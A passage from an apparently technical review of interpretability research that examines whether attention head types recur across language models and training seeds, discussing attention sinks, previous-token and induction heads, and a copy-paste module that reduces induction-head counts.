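The row for sequences doesn't test whether successor heads recur, because Xu selected the heads in it by attention alone. In Pythia the top head, L3H5, doesn't even meet the attention criterion, since it puts 91% of its attention on the previous token and 7% on the current one. In OLMo the selected heads act before the first MLP layer has produced the effective embeddings that the successor score uses. Scoring the OV circuits of all three models would take little computing and would show whether each has a successor head. Ablating those heads would then show whether the models' performance on sequences depends on them.

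Attention sinks cause a similar problem. By Xu's measure, 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B mainly attend to the first token, compared with 68% in OLMoE and 78% in OLMo. Four of the five heads he first selected for variable binding in Pythia were sinks that also attended to the cities, and removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. When he excluded sinks, the next five heads supported the task. In OLMo, however, excluding sinks removed the heads that mattered. A rule that finds a type of head in one model can therefore fail in another because the models have different proportions of unrelated heads.

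Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do IOI. Its top prediction was the right name on 13% of prompts, and it ranked the right name above the other name on 57%, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it did so on 99.3%. The two sets of prompts look similar, and Xu doesn't explain the gap. Part of the reason could be that he chose single-token names for the three larger models but doesn't mention checking that they are single tokens for GPT-2. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, at about the same size as GPT-2 small, also chooses the right name almost every time by the end of training, which supports Wang and colleagues' result. If Xu's result is an error, it doesn't affect the three-model comparison, but it undermines his reason for treating one billion parameters as the smallest scale at which IOI can be studied.

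### The same model trained again

Xu had only one training run of each model, so he can't say whether a second OLMo would also rely most on S-inhibition heads. Researchers can test this by training the same architecture several times from different random starting weights, or *seeds*.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, did so for previous token heads, using nine seeds each of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He gave each model ten stories of about 1,000 words and calculated the average attention that head $h$ pays to the preceding token:

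$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,i-1)$$

Here $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the one before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. For each seed, he plotted the highest value across heads at each of 16 checkpoints.

Strong previous token attention appeared around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, in every size of model. The curves for models of the same size with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for models of different sizes 0.95. Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier, faster and more strongly. The heads' location was much less consistent than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter models, for instance, they formed in one of two layers depending on the seed.

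Trott argues that researchers should therefore specify in what respect two heads are "the same". Heads can match in function, time of formation, position, connections to other components, or weight geometry. His data support a match in timing and only a weak match in position.

They can't show whether one head keeps the role, because the highest-scoring head may differ between checkpoints. Only a few of the 16 checkpoints come after step 1,000, so a change like the one in L4H6 could easily fall between them. Trott also measured only attention and did not ablate any heads.

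There is some causal evidence that copy-suppression heads recur across seeds. *Copying Before Suppression* includes experiments on two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained separately. At step 1,500, ablating the head that would later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect in either model. By the end of training, the task had come to depend on that head, and the same ablation lowered the logit difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other. The head was in a different location in each model.

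The dip also recurred in nine more runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, which used different seeds, data orders or starting weights. All nine fell below chance, to an average of 27.7%. OLMo 1B also dipped, to 43.7% at an early checkpoint. The researchers didn't identify individual copying and suppressing heads in OLMo, so the shared dip is only indirect evidence that the same two types of head produce it there. None of these experiments scored successor heads or mover heads across seeds.

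### A model with its own copying module

If head types recur because every model learns to solve the same problem with the same mechanisms, giving a model a different mechanism should change which heads form. Godey and Artzi (2026) test this in *Copy-Paste Language Models*. They note that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus have already occurred within the same 4,000-token context, so training strongly favors copying in every model.

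They added a module after the last layer that points at earlier positions in the text and predicts the tokens found there. The model's final prediction mixes the two sources:

$$p(v)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocab}}(v)+\lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

Here $p_{\text{vocab}}$ is the ordinary prediction, $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the copying module's prediction, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the model computes at each position. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and "Mary" gets 10% from the ordinary prediction and 90% from the copying module, its final probability is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.58, or 58%.

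Godey and Artzi trained models of 1.7 billion parameters with and without the module, using the same data and settings. They ran a version of Olsson and colleagues' test on a repeated string of random tokens, 128 tokens long in total, and counted a head as an induction head if it put more than 30% of its attention on the right token. The models with the module had 4 such heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the models without it. They still copied better, and those that could attend to the whole text predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested.

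Induction heads have the best evidence of recurrence of any type, but their number still fell by more than two-thirds when the architecture included a module that offered another way to copy. Some remained, which suggests that they do something the module doesn't, or that they form before the module works well. The count uses a 30% cut-off and measures only attention, so it would miss copying spread weakly across many heads.

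Godey and Artzi did not count mover or copy-suppression heads. Counting copy-suppression heads would be especially useful. The module adds its prediction after the last layer, so no attention head can suppress it. One hypothesis from McDougall and colleagues is that negative heads form mainly to correct copying by earlier heads. If so, models with the module should have fewer negative heads.
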